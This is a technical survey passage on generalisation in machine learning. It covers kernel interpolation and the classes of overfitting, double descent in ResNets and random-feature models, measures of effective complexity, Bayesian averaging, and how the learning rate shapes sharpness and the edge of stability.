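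### Three kinds of overfitting

*Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* (Mallinar, Simon and colleagues, 2022) classifies methods by the limit of their test error as the data set grows and the input dimension stays fixed. In classification, a catastrophic method does no better than guessing in this limit. For kernel regression without a penalty, the class depends on how fast the kernel's eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … decay. These eigenvalues correspond to the input variances in linear regression.

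| Regime | Limit of test error in regression | Eigenvalue decay that produces it | Methods that fit exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | σ² | like 1/(i lnᵅ i), with α > 1 | singular weights |
| Tempered | finite but above σ² | like 1/iᵅ, with α > 1 | one nearest neighbour, simplices, Laplace kernel, ReLU tangent kernels |
| Catastrophic | infinite | at least as fast as i^(−ln i) | Gaussian kernel, regression at the interpolation threshold |

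The theory behind the middle column assigns each eigenvalue a learned fraction Lᵢ = λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ), where κ is the number that makes all the fractions add up to n. With enough data, the test error is about

σ² × n / (n − (L₁² + L₂² + …)).

If the model learned n directions completely and ignored the rest, the squares of the learned fractions would also add up to n and the error would be infinite. If it learned a small fraction of each of very many directions, the squares would add up to almost nothing and the error would be σ². The effective ranks in linear regression describe the same effect. When eigenvalues decay like 1/iᵅ, the squares add up to (1 − 1/α)n, so the limit is exactly ασ².

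For the Laplace kernel and the tangent kernels of ReLU networks, α is 1 + 1/d, so fitting the noise adds σ²/d to the test error, or 10% of σ² in ten dimensions. The formula approximates the kernel's features as random Gaussian variables. In one dimension it predicts an increase of σ², but there the Laplace fit approaches straight lines between neighbouring points, which add only two thirds of σ². The Gaussian kernel's good results on MNIST are consistent with its place in the table, because in simulations the data set size at which its error began to diverge rose with the dimension, and MNIST images have 784 pixels.

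ReLU networks trained to 100% accuracy also showed tempered overfitting. Mallinar and colleagues trained a large convolutional network to separate animals from vehicles in CIFAR-10 after flipping some of the labels. As the training set grew, the error on clean test images levelled off above zero. Across their classification experiments, it seemed to approach the share of flipped labels, which is also the limit for the nearest-neighbour rule. Even with slight noise, a smaller network did not learn that every label should be the same.

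Early-stopped networks behaved benignly. In one regression test, the correct answer was always 1 and the label noise had variance 1. The network came close to the best possible error early in training, but once its training error fell below the noise variance, its test error rose and settled at a higher level. This supports early stopping, at least for noisy data, though the networks and data sets were of moderate size.

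So far, theory covers only special cases of trained networks. According to *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (Karhadkar, Sietsema and colleagues, 2026), Guy Kornowski and colleagues proved that two-layer networks trained on n examples of constant data with flipped labels overfit benignly if the dimension is at least of order n² ln n, but only temperately in one dimension. For n = 100, n² ln n is about 46,000.

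### Why smooth fits fail in few dimensions

Rakhlin and Zhai (2018) proved in *Consistency of Interpolation with Laplace Kernels is a High-Dimensional Phenomenon* that the excess error of the exact Laplace fit stays above a positive constant in any fixed odd dimension, even if the kernel's width depends on the data. They expect the same in even dimensions.

Their proof compares the width of the kernel with the typical distance between neighbouring training inputs, n^(−1/d). If the kernel is much narrower, the fit drops towards zero between the training inputs and misses the signal. Otherwise, the fit changes too slowly to recover near an input with a wrong label, and it stays wrong over a ball around that input. The ball's radius is proportional to n^(−1/d), so its volume is proportional to 1/n. Since a constant share of the n labels is noisy, the balls together fill a constant share of the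 space, however large n is.

A model need not fit the labels exactly to suffer this damage. In *Mind the spikes*, Haas, Holzmüller and colleagues (2023) proved that it occurs whenever the training error falls below σ² by a fixed fraction and the function's norm is at most a constant multiple of the minimum-norm fit's. This includes kernel models trained by gradient descent for long enough to fit part of the noise. The theorem also covers the tangent kernels of ReLU networks of any fixed depth with at least two layers, for inputs on part of a sphere. For such inputs, overfitting in very wide networks with nearly constant kernels is therefore tempered at best.

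These results use norms built from squared derivatives. Karhadkar and colleagues extended them to Sobolev norms, which average the pth powers of a function and its derivatives up to order k, for any p ≥ 1 and a limited range of k. If an exact fit to d-dimensional data has at most γ times the smallest possible norm, its excess error is at least a constant times γ^(−pd/(kp − d)), however much data there is.

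The exponent reflects how fast the norm grows as bumps get narrower. An exact fit can place a bump on each training input, and the norm of a bump of radius δ grows like δ^(−(k − d/p)). With three input dimensions and k = p = 2, this is 1/√δ. Doubling the norm therefore allows bumps a quarter as wide, which take up 1/64 of the volume, and the lower bound on the error also falls by a factor of 64. For the overfitting to become benign, the fit's norm has to keep growing relative to the minimum.

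### Adding spikes on purpose

Haas and colleagues obtained benign overfitting in any fixed dimension by changing the norm that the fit minimises. They added a small, extremely narrow kernel to an ordinary smooth one. The narrow part absorbs the noise very close to each training input and has almost no effect on predictions elsewhere.

Suppose the smooth kernel is the constant 1, the narrow kernel has height 1 and reaches no other training input, and 100 training labels average 5. The exact fit predicts 500/101, or about 4.95, at almost every new input, and spikes at each training input to match its label. Ridge regression on the constant with a penalty of 1 gives the same prediction without the spikes. The narrow kernel plays the same role as the artificial features of Muthukumar and colleagues, which are zero at all new inputs. Haas and colleagues proved that, with suitable widths and heights,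 the fit's error falls at the best possible rate as the training set grows.

The same change works for very wide networks. Haas and colleagues proved that adding a small, rapidly oscillating sine wave to the ReLU can make overfitting benign. They also trained a finite two-layer network of this kind on a small data set with two-dimensional inputs. It fitted the noisy labels and predicted well without early stopping, unlike the plain ReLU network. When they put the trained weights into a network with ordinary ReLUs, the spikes disappeared and the smooth function remained.

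Spikes are harmless only if new inputs arrive by chance, because an opponent who can move an input slightly can move it onto a spike. Belkin, Hsu and Mitra proved that if every label has some chance of being wrong, an exact fit with nearly optimal error still has misclassified points arbitrarily close to every input once the data set is large enough. Together, these points take up almost no space. They suggest this as a cause of adversarial examples, which are inputs that a network misclassifies after a tiny change.

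*On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression* (2026) calculates how much error interpolation adds when an adversary can move an input by a distance of up to r. Even the best exact fit then has an additional error of the order of the largest squared noise among the training examples within distance r of the input. With Gaussian noise of variance σ² and 100 training examples within that distance, the largest squared noise is on average almost 8σ².

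## Widening a network past the size at which it can just fit its data

Nearest-neighbour rules and kernel machines keep the whole training set, so they have no size to choose, but researchers can train narrow and wide versions of a neural network on the same data. In linear regression with uncorrelated features, the test error peaks when there are as many parameters as examples and then falls again. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) showed in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* that neural networks and several other kinds of model can follow this pattern, which they named double descent.

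A clear example is a two-layer network that keeps its random first-layer weights and fits only the output weights, by least squares. When many sets of output weights fit the data exactly, the one with the smallest norm is used. On 10,000 MNIST digits, the test error first followed the classical U-shape as hidden units were added. It then peaked at 10,000 units, where the classifier had no predictive ability. With more units, the error fell again, to below the bottom of the U.

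Belkin and colleagues also trained all the weights of a network with one hidden layer, on 4,000 images of digits. With ten outputs per image, an exact fit under squared loss must satisfy 40,000 equations, and the interpolation threshold was at about 40,000 parameters, or 50 hidden units. The test error again improved beyond that threshold. By the same count, an exact fit to ImageNet would take about a billion parameters, so they expected the classical U-shaped curve of test error to describe many ImageNet networks. But 100% training accuracy is easier to reach than zero squared loss. Zhang and colleagues trained an Inception V3 network, which has a small fraction of a billion parameters, to nearly 100% training accuracy on random ImageNet labels.

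Researchers had described this pattern before it was named double descent. *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (2020) cites a 1989 paper by F. Vallet and colleagues on learning Boolean functions with a minimum-norm fit, and work by Manfred Opper and colleagues from 1990. Belkin and colleagues suggest that statisticians mostly overlooked the pattern because classical studies usually had a small, fixed set of features, and those with flexible models almost always used some regularisation, which can hide the peak.

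### ResNets of increasing width

In *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) looked for the same curve in networks closer to those used in practice. Their main model was ResNet18, an 18-layer convolutional network with shortcut connections around some of its layers. Its four groups of layers have k, 2k, 4k and 8k filters, with k = 64 in the standard version. They varied k and trained each network with Adam for 4,000 epochs, much longer than usual, at a learning rate of 0.0001. To add label noise, they gave a fixed share of the training images random wrong labels, which stayed the same throughout training.

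On CIFAR-10 with 15% label noise, the test error fell as the network widened, rose to a peak near the width where the training error reached about zero, and then fell again. Without added noise, the test error plateaued around that width instead of peaking. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of ten, it peaked even without added noise.

Nakkiran and colleagues therefore doubt that randomness in the labels is the fundamental cause of the peak. If a fixed but very complicated rule decided which labels to change, the labels would be predictable in principle, but a network that could not learn the rule would behave exactly as it does with random noise. They think noise strengthens the peak by widening the mismatch between the data and what the network can easily express.

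The peak in test error moved whenever the interpolation threshold moved. Label noise, data augmentation and additional training examples all make the training set harder to fit, and each shifted the peak towards wider networks.

### Effective model complexity

The number of parameters cannot predict where the peak lies, because noise and augmentation move it without changing the network. Nakkiran and colleagues instead define the effective model complexity of a training procedure as

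the largest n for which the average training error on n examples is at most ε.

The training procedure includes the architecture, the optimiser, the learning rate and the number of steps. With the training error threshold ε set to 0.1, a network counts as fitting its data at 90% training accuracy, a looser standard than the 100% that defines interpolation elsewhere. For regression on fixed random features, the effective model complexity is the number of features.

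They conjecture that the effect of raising this number depends on how it compares with the actual number of training examples. If it is much smaller or much larger, any change that raises it should lower the test error. If the two are about equal, such a change may lower or raise the error. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension and Rademacher complexity could not replace this number, because neither depends on the true labels or the training procedure, which both affect where the peak lies.

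The conjecture is informal. Nakkiran and colleagues have no principled way to choose ε, and they cannot say in advance how wide the critical interval around the threshold will be. Finding a network's effective model complexity requires training it on data sets of different sizes. These limits make the idea more useful for organising results than for predicting them.

### Training for longer

Longer training lets a network fit more examples, so the conjecture implies that a network of fixed size can cross the threshold during a single run. Nakkiran and colleagues observed this on CIFAR-10 with 20% label noise. In a large ResNet18, test error fell, rose as the network began to fit the wrong labels, and then fell again. In a medium-sized network that could only just fit the data, it fell and then rose, so stopping early was best. In a network too small to fit the data, it fell throughout training.

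The learning rate affects when a network first fits its training data, and the peak in test error moves with that time. Double descent appeared with Adam, plain SGD and SGD with momentum, each tested with several initial learning rates. It also appeared with all three learning rate schedules: constant, decreasing with the inverse square root of the number of steps, and cut whenever the training loss stopped improving.

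Someone who stops training when the test error starts to rise may therefore stop too soon. In some runs with 10% label noise, the final test error was lower than its first minimum. But the network has to be large enough to get well past the threshold, and the runs lasted thousands of epochs.

### When more data hurts

Adding training examples usually lowers the test error at a given network size, but it also moves the peak in test error towards larger networks, so at some sizes adding examples can raise the test error.

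Nakkiran and colleagues found that more training data can raise a network's test loss. They trained transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, to translate German to English using either 4,000 or 18,000 sentences. The larger data set gave a lower test loss at most network sizes, but a higher one at some intermediate sizes. On CIFAR-10, they found a range of widths at which training on four times as many images brought no improvement.

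*More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019) shows the same effect without a neural network, as in the earlier example of a model with 1,810 features. In the translation experiment, adding sentences hurt because the models were trained to completion. When Nakkiran and colleagues stopped each run at its best point, more sentences always helped.

### Why the error peaks

Nakkiran and colleagues argue that, at the threshold, effectively only one model fits the training data. If some labels are wrong, fitting them ruins that model's predictions elsewhere. A larger model can fit the same labels in many ways, and SGD can find one whose other predictions are not much affected by the wrong labels. "One model" is a loose description for a network, because swapping two hidden units gives another set of weights for the same function. The argument is rigorous only for linear models.

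"Deep Double Descent" reports an experiment in which five ResNets of the same width, each trained with its own random draw of 15% label noise, voted on each test image. Voting helped most near the width at which the networks could just fit their training data, as one would expect if the noise has most influence on the fit there.

The effect of having more exact fits to choose from is easiest to see in one dimension. Belkin and colleagues fitted ten points with random ReLU features, using the minimum-norm solution. With 40 features the curve was jagged, and its coefficients had a scaled norm of about 695. With 4,000 features the curve passed through the same points much more smoothly, and the scaled norm was about 159. In their experiment on MNIST, the norm was largest at the interpolation threshold and fell steadily as they added features. The falling norm explains the second descent in test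 error only if smooth functions suit the data, which Belkin and colleagues assume is true of real problems.

Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, compare the threshold to a phase transition, such as the freezing of water, because the variance of the fitted model diverges there. The comparison fits linear regression best, since the formula for its error goes to infinity at the threshold. The peaks measured in trained networks are finite and sometimes flatten into a plateau.

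### Around a mislabelled image

Windows on Theory's *Deep Double Descent* (2019), a blog post by one of Nakkiran's co-authors, describes a degree-1,000 polynomial, fitted by gradient descent, that passes through every noisy training point but otherwise stays close to the true curve. Many people pictured large networks the same way, with a narrow spike at each wrong label.

Gamba, Englesson and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation*, tested this picture on image classifiers. For each training image, they measured how steeply the loss changes and how strongly it curves as the image changes. (In earlier sections, sharpness describes how the loss curves as the weights change.) They measured this along paths of increasingly altered copies of the image, for example with different colours or a small shift, which kept the paths close to realistic photographs.

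The loss around both correctly and wrongly labelled images was steepest and most curved near the interpolation threshold, where networks are just large enough to fit the data. The peaks were higher around the wrongly labelled images. In much larger networks, the loss was smooth around both, and the networks confidently predicted the wrong label over a wide region around a mislabelled image.

The networks with a wide region of wrong predictions had lower test error than those with a spike. One likely reason is that the region consists of altered versions of a single training photograph, and few new photographs are that similar to it. The measurements used only training data and correlated strongly with the test error. But Gamba and colleagues also found settings in which the loss became smoother and the test error did not improve.

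### What the horizontal axis counts

*A U-turn on Double Descent* (Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar, 2023) argues that double descent in simpler models results from plotting two kinds of complexity on one axis. Belkin and colleagues had reported double descent in decision trees, which sort inputs into groups called leaves and predict the average label of each leaf. To add parameters, they first gave a single tree more leaves. Once the tree fitted the data exactly and could grow no further, they averaged more and more full-size trees. The error started to fall again at the point where they switched from growing one tree to averaging many.

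Curth and colleagues varied the number of leaves per tree and the number of trees separately. Adding leaves gave a U-shaped or L-shaped error curve, and adding trees only lowered the error. They could move the peak or remove it by switching earlier from adding leaves to adding trees.

In linear regression the switch is less obvious. With n examples and more than n features, the minimum-norm solution is the same as ordinary least squares on n combinations of the features, derived from the inputs without using the labels. Beyond the threshold, extra features improve these combinations, but the number of fitted coefficients stays at n. Curth and colleagues again moved the peak by limiting the number of combinations, and also produced several peaks. A second descent also occurred in models that never fitted their training data.

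They then replaced the parameter count with an effective number of parameters. Each of these models predicts a weighted sum of the training labels. To get the effective number, they sum the squared weights for each input, average over the inputs of interest, and multiply by n, the number of training examples. For a model that averages the labels of the k nearest neighbours, the effective number is n/k.

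Suppose ten full-size trees each fit the same 10,000 training examples, with one example in each leaf. At a training input, every tree returns that input's label, so the effective number of parameters is 10,000. At a new input, the ten trees may return ten different labels, each with a weight of 0.1. The squared weights add up to 0.1, so the effective number is 1,000, although the forest has ten times as many leaves as a single tree. When Curth and colleagues plotted test error against the effective number at new inputs, the double descent curves became U-shaped.

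This measure has a weakness. As with the neighbour rules, the squared weights also set the error from label noise, so the new horizontal axis already contains part of what the vertical axis shows. Allerbo and Schön (2026), in *A Rigorous, Tractable Measure of Model Complexity*, raise this objection and propose a measure that does not depend on the error. They compare the model's features for pairs of inputs, using the tangent kernel for neural networks, and compute

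complexity = 1 − average squared cosine of the angle between the two feature vectors.

A model whose features are the same for every input can only predict a constant and has a complexity of 0. If the features of different inputs are all at right angles, each prediction can vary freely and the complexity is 1. Adding trees to a forest raises this complexity but lowers the effective number of parameters. When complexity is measured this way, double descent still occurs for random features and forests but is much less obvious for neural networks and boosting. The disagreement is partly about whether complexity should describe the functions a model could produce or the one it has learned.

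### Effective parameters in neural networks

Curth and colleagues deliberately left out neural networks, whose predictions are not simple weighted sums of the training labels. Jeffares, Curth and van der Schaar (2024) included them in *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* by treating the network as linear during each training step and recomputing its gradients before the next. With squared loss, each step adds a weighted sum of the training labels to the prediction, and the steps together give one set of weights per input. The approximation is accurate only when the learning rate is small, because a large step changes the gradients too much.

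Networks with one hidden layer, trained to tell cats from dogs in CIFAR-10, reproduced the double descent curve. As the networks widened, their effective number of parameters kept rising at the training images, but at the test images it fell once the networks had passed the width at which they could just fit the training data. The wider networks were therefore averaging over more training labels when they classified new images, even though they fitted the training images more closely.

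Another proposal is effective dimensionality, which uses the curvature of the training loss to estimate how many directions in weight space the data determine. Computing it takes only the training data. *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models* (2020) reports that, among networks with almost no training loss, effective dimensionality accounts for nearly all the differences in test error. Wilson favours this explanation because larger models that fit equally well can be more compressible, which is consistent with the compression bounds described earlier. Curth and colleagues object that in linear regression effective dimensionality does not fall once there are more parameters than examples, so it cannot explain the second descent there.

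### Where the peak does not appear

OpenAI's summary of the research, *Deep double descent*, limits the finding to training without early stopping or regularisation. Stopping each run at its best point removed the peak in most of the experiments, but not for ResNets on CIFAR-100 without label noise. The peak's disappearance is consistent with the researchers' conjecture, because a network that stops training before it fits its data never reaches the threshold.

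Regularisation can also remove the peak in linear regression if it is strong enough, as the best ridge penalty does. When Nakkiran and colleagues varied the weight decay on a ResNet18 of fixed size, the test error followed a similar double descent curve. Reducing the weight decay had much the same effect as enlarging the network. *Class-wise Activation Unravelling the Engima of Deep Double Descent* (2024) also concludes that a peak at the threshold is not universal in deep learning, and attributes the peak to the relationship between model and task.

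Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, point out that the peak generally does not appear in scaling studies, which measure how error changes as models and data sets grow. Their examples are two well-known studies of language models, from 2020 and 2022, and one of vision transformers. They suggest that regularisation may be the reason, including early stopping and the regularising effect of SGD. Belkin and colleagues' estimate for ImageNet suggests that the models may also be far too small to fit their data exactly, which would keep them on the first descent, where a larger model is better.

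Jeffares and van der Schaar conclude that double descent is an edge case with little bearing on practical training, and that explaining it for its own sake is no more useful than solving a puzzle. They do value it as a test for broader theories. It led researchers to re-examine the bias-variance trade-off and prompted Reinhard Heckel and Fatih Yilmaz to develop rules for setting a different learning rate in each layer. The argument that it has little practical relevance is strongest for the largest models, but a network trained to completion on a small, noisy data set can still be close to the size at which it can just fit its data.

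### Averaging over many networks

The peak also depends on whether the prediction comes from one network or an average of many. Suppose one network assigns the correct class a probability of 0.99 and another assigns it 0.01. Their cross-entropies are about 0.01 and 4.6, so the average loss is 2.3. If their probabilities are averaged first, the correct class gets 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. Averaging helps most when the networks are confident and disagree.

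Bayesian prediction averages over all possible settings of the weights, giving more influence to those that fit the data well and were plausible beforehand. *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models* cites a 2020 result by Wilson and Pavel Izmailov that thorough averaging of this kind eliminates double descent.

Cheng and Spiegel (2026), in *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression*, used it to investigate where the peak comes from. They trained five-layer convolutional networks of 13 or more widths on CIFAR-10, with either 20% or all of the labels replaced by random ones. At each width they ran ordinary SGD eight times from different starting weights, and eight chains of a noisy version of SGD that approximates Bayesian averaging. The noisy version pulls the weights towards values considered plausible before seeing the data and adds a small random change to every weight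 at each step, so the weights keep moving among plausible settings. The learning rate sets the size of these changes, which have a standard deviation of 0.002 at the initial rate of 0.1.

With 20% random labels, the test loss of ordinary SGD had the usual peak near the threshold, while the Bayesian average showed no marked peak. The gap was larger with entirely random labels. At width 14, the average test loss was 8.659 for SGD and 2.303 for the Bayesian average. A loss of 2.303 (−ln 0.1) is what a model gets by giving each of the ten classes a probability of 0.1, which is the best possible on random labels. A loss of 8.659 corresponds to giving the correct class a probability of about 1 in 5,800. Every classifier is wrong about 90% of the time on random labels, so the peak comes from SGD's overconfidence in its wrong predictions.

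Cheng and Spiegel prove an upper bound on the excess test loss that has four terms. The first comes from the mismatch between the data and the model class. The second is the unavoidable loss from not knowing the right parameters, which cannot fall as the class grows. The third depends on the choice of prior, and the fourth is the extra loss from using one best-fitting model instead of the Bayesian average. With random labels the mismatch term is zero, because a network can produce uniform probabilities by setting its last layer to zero. The large gap in the experiment therefore suggests that the fourth term is a major cause of the peak. This does not prove that the fourth term dominates in general, because the bound is only an upper bound and Cheng and Spiegel did not estimate the other terms for these networks.

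Unlike SGD, the Bayesian average combines many networks, and those networks are not simply fitted to every label. Averaging independently trained SGD networks helps to separate the effects of these two differences. When Cheng and Spiegel did this with 20% random labels, the peak in classification error disappeared for ensembles of 32 or more networks. With entirely random labels, the peak in the loss shrank but was still there with 16 networks, the most they tried. Averaging alone therefore removes the peak when 20% of the labels are random, but may not when all of them are. Their Bayesian average is also approximate. Running the chains for longer or with a smaller learning rate changed its loss by less than 0.02, though the individual predictions still shifted.

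## The same classifier trained at different learning rates

Unlike a network's width, the learning rate η doesn't affect which functions the network can compute, only which one training returns. If copies of one network start from the same weights, train on the same images with full-batch gradient descent at different learning rates, and stop at the same training loss, any difference in how well they predict must come from η.

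### A curve of exact fits

The effect is easiest to see in the first section's a × b × x model. With its two weights renamed x and y and the input fixed at 1, the loss is ½(1 − xy)². At the exact fits, where xy = 1, the sharpness is x² + y². An exact fit is unstable if its sharpness exceeds 2/η, so (4, 0.25) is unstable once η exceeds about 0.125. The flattest exact fits, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), are stable for η up to 1, and above that gradient descent cannot settle at any exact fit.

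The limit rules some points out but doesn't determine which of the others gradient descent reaches. Gonon, Mușat and colleagues (2026), in *minimal sharpness and l2 norm at stable learning rates*, show how the path depends on η. Gradient flow never changes the difference x² − y². From (3, 0), where the difference is 9, it ends at the exact fit with the same difference, which has a sharpness of about 9.2. A step of gradient descent multiplies the difference by

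1 − η²(xy − 1)².

Each step therefore brings the two weights closer to equal size, and the effect is stronger when η or the error is larger. From (3, 0) with η = 0.2, gradient descent ends at a sharpness of about 8.4, although 9.2 would also have been below the stability limit of 10. If η is too high for the part of the curve that the weights are approaching, they jump from one side of the curve to the other and the error grows. The larger error brings the weights closer to equal size faster, so the oscillation moves them to a flatter part of the curve, where they can settle.

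Gonon and colleagues ran gradient descent from a grid of starting points within distance 3 of the origin. The median final sharpness stayed near the minimum of 2 at every stable learning rate they tried, and almost no run spent time near the stability limit unless η was about 0.9 or more. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) note in *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example* that training on simple problems such as matrix factorisation often ends with a sharpness well below 2/η, whereas deep networks end just below it.

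In the two-weight model, the sharpness on the curve, x² + y², is also the squared length of the weight vector, so the flattest exact fit is the minimum-norm solution. In most networks, the flattest and minimum-norm solutions are different.

### Why networks end up at the stability limit

As the first section described, a network's sharpness tends to rise until it reaches 2/η, where η is the learning rate. Cohen and colleagues call this progressive sharpening. They approximated gradient flow for a VGG, a convolutional network, on CIFAR-10. The network's sharpness rose from 6.3 to a peak of 2,227.6 by the time it reached 99% training accuracy. To stay stable along this path, gradient descent would need η below about 0.0009 and at least 16,622 steps. With η = 0.16, it took 329 steps, although the stability limit at that rate is 12.5, about twice the starting sharpness.

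In many networks, though not all, gradient descent closely follows the gradient flow path until the sharpness reaches 2/η. Up to that point, the learning rate η only sets how fast training moves along the path. The two paths then separate and the sharpness stays near 2/η, a phase called the edge of stability. Cohen and colleagues tested whether η was what limited the sharpness. They trained a network at η = 2/200 until its sharpness levelled off near 200, then lowered η to 2/300 at step 6,000. The sharpness immediately began to rise and stopped at about 300. They compare this to minimising the loss under a constraint, with η setting the maximum sharpness allowed.

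Progressive sharpening is weaker in wide or shallow networks and on easy tasks. This agrees with tangent kernel theory, in which curvature barely changes in a very wide network. According to *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026), progressive sharpening happens only if the sharpness starts below the level at which it would stabilise and the learning rate is small enough for it to rise. Cohen and colleagues could not explain why sharpness rises.

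They also left open why training doesn't diverge at the limit. Wang and Roberts (2025), in *Training Instabilities Induce Flatness Bias in Gradient Descent*, followed one episode of instability in a fully connected network trained on small pictures of clothing. The sharpness reached 2/η at epoch 131, and the weights began to swing across the valley in growing jumps. Near epoch 149 the sharpness fell abruptly, and by epoch 154 training was stable again. Wang and Roberts conjecture that the steepest directions of the loss rotate during the swings until the weights happen to reach a flatter orientation. *The Origin of Edge of Stability* (2026) analyses two-layer linear networks and finds that an oscillation between two points emerges continuously once η passes the threshold, so crossing it need not cause a sudden blow-up.

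Instability can speed up training even in a convex problem. Wu and colleagues describe a proof for logistic regression, a linear classifier trained with cross-entropy, on data that a linear rule can separate perfectly. The loss has no finite minimum and becomes flatter as the weights grow, so a run that starts by oscillating eventually reaches a region where its learning rate is stable. If the number of steps T is large enough for the data set and the learning rate η is proportional to T, the loss falls to the order of 1/T². On some data sets, a run whose loss falls at every step cannot reach a loss below the order of 1/T. Ignoring constants, after 1,000 steps the first loss would be a millionth and the second a thousandth.

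### Smaller norm or lower sharpness

In *Conflicting Biases at the Edge of Stability*, Matveev, Fojtik and colleagues (2026) measured how the learning rate affects the trained network. They trained their basic classifier, which has two hidden layers of 200 ReLU units, on the first 5,000 images of MNIST or CIFAR-10 by full-batch gradient descent. They first approximated gradient flow and recorded its peak sharpness, s, on the way to a chosen training loss. Then they trained the same network from the same starting weights at 20 or more learning rates, from a quarter of 2/s up to rates at which training diverged. Each run stopped at the chosen loss, often 0.01, rather than at 100% accuracy, so some of these networks fit their data only approximately.

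The finished networks fell into two groups, with an abrupt change at a critical learning rate of about 2/s. Below it, the final sharpness and weight norm hardly depended on η and matched those of gradient flow, although the weights themselves were still a noticeable distance from the gradient flow solution. Above it, the final sharpness followed 2/η, so doubling the learning rate halved it, while the sum of the absolute weights grew roughly in proportion to the increase in η. No single learning rate therefore gave both the smallest norm and the lowest sharpness.

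The critical rate depends on when training stops. Training to a lower loss lets gradient flow sharpen further, which raises s and lowers 2/s. The loss function also affects the final sharpness. With cross-entropy, the sharpness still climbed to about 2/η during training but then fell, ending below 2/η.

Matveev and colleagues found the same trade-off in convolutional networks, a ResNet and a vision transformer, and on the full data sets. It also appeared on tables of housing and medical data, in a sequence-reversal task, and with SGD. There were exceptions. When they widened the two hidden layers on MNIST to 400 units or more, the norm first fell above the critical rate and then stayed nearly constant. When they multiplied all the starting weights by 10, the sharpness was highest at the start of training, training diverged at rates below 2/s, and the final norm decreased as η rose.

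### What counts as a moderate learning rate

The solutions that match gradient flow never had the lowest test loss, although they usually had the smallest norm. Beyond the critical rate, the results varied across the 48 configurations that Matveev and colleagues list. The test loss was clearly lowest at an intermediate learning rate in 18 of them and clearly was not in another 18, and they marked the other 12 as inconclusive. Whenever the best rate was clearly at one end of the range, it was the high end. The 48 cases are not independent, since several are the same network stopped at a different training loss. On 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with squared loss, networks with two hidden layers had no intermediate optimum at any width from 200 to 2,000 units, while those with four or six hidden layers did. The effect of depth was less clear on MNIST.

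To see how an intermediate learning rate can give the lowest test error, Matveev and colleagues studied a model that predicts w₁²x₁ + w₂²x₂ and has a single training example, with input (0.5, 3) and label 1. The true rule is x₁ + x₂ plus noise, so without noise the label would have been 3.5. An exact fit satisfies 0.5w₁² + 3w₂² = 1 and has sharpness w₁² + 36w₂². The table compares three exact fits. The last column is the expected squared error on new data beyond the unavoidable noise, for independent inputs of variance 1.

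| Exact fit | w₁² | w₂² | Squared norm | Sharpness | Highest stable η | Excess error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest norm | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 12 | 0.17 | 1.44 |
| Best predictions | 0.86 | 0.19 | 1.05 | 7.7 | 0.26 | 0.68 |
| Lowest sharpness | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

From small, equal starting weights, gradient flow ends near the exact fit with the smallest norm, because the second input is larger and its weight grows faster. Above η = 0.17 that fit is unstable, so gradient descent oscillates away from it and settles near the first exact fit that is flat enough to be stable. Raising η to 0.26 brings the final weights closer to the best fit, and raising it further takes them past it.

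The flattest fit predicts worst of the three, but every run that converged above the critical learning rate predicted better than the minimum-norm fit. Gradient descent never reached the flattest fits because training diverged at many learning rates for which flat enough exact fits still existed. Matveev and colleagues suggest that this may also be why some of their networks don't show the right-hand side of the U. They found the reverse order in a two-example classification problem. When the inputs have many dimensions and one class is spread almost evenly around the other, the flattest classifier misclassifies half of the surrounding class, while the classifier with the widest margin misclassifies nearly all of it.

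A moderate learning rate, in this sense, is above 2/s but well below the rate at which training diverges. The same rate can be moderate for one network and low for another, because s depends on the architecture, the data, the starting weights and the target loss. For the VGG above, 2/s is about 0.0009, and Cohen and colleagues used a rate of 0.16, which is almost 180 times as high. A rate low enough to keep the loss falling at every step is usually too low to count as moderate.

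### Starting high and then decaying

Practitioners usually start training with a high learning rate and cut it when progress stalls. Li, Wei and Ma (2019), in *Towards Explaining the Regularization Effect of Initial Large Learning Rate*, compared a wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 by SGD from a rate of 0.1 with the same network trained from 0.01. Until epoch 60, the network that started at 0.01 was more accurate on both training and validation images. After the rates were cut, the network that started at 0.1 overtook it on validation images.

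Li and colleagues explain that the learning rate changes the order in which a network learns patterns. Their constructed data contain two kinds. The first is noisy, so the network needs many examples to learn it, but a simple rule can fit it. The second has little noise and can be learned from a few examples, but it needs a more complicated rule. Of the examples, 20% contain only the first pattern, 20% only the second and 60% both. At a low rate, the network quickly memorises the second pattern and uses it to classify the mixed examples correctly, so it has to learn the first pattern from the 20% of examples that contain only that pattern. At a high rate, noise in the training steps keeps disturbing the precise arrangement of units that the second pattern requires. The network therefore learns the first pattern from all 80% of the examples that contain it, and learns the second once the rate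 falls. Li and colleagues proved this for a two-layer network, using Gaussian noise in place of the noise from small batches.

They then built a similar situation with photographs by adding an easily memorised patch of 7 × 7 pixels to some CIFAR-10 images. About 20% of the training images had no patch, 16% had only a patch and 64% had both. The network trained at a low rate learned the patch almost immediately and reached 70% accuracy on ordinary photographs, compared with about 83% when trained on the original data set. The network with the high starting rate didn't use the patch until the rate fell. Adding noise inside a network trained at a low rate had a similar effect to a high starting rate, and on ordinary CIFAR-10 it raised validation accuracy by 4.72 percentage points. This supports the idea that noise is part of the benefit, but it can't be all of it, because the networks of Matveev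 and colleagues trained without random batches and still did best above the critical rate.

The starting rate can also be too high. In *Where Do Large Learning Rates Lead Us?*, Sadrtdinov, Kodryan and colleagues (2024) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 by SGD at many constant rates, fixing the length of its weight vector so that the effective learning rate stayed constant throughout training. At low rates, the network converged to a minimum. At medium rates, the loss levelled off and kept fluctuating without reaching a minimum, and at high rates the network did no better than guessing. They then continued each run at a low rate, or averaged the weights from several points in it.

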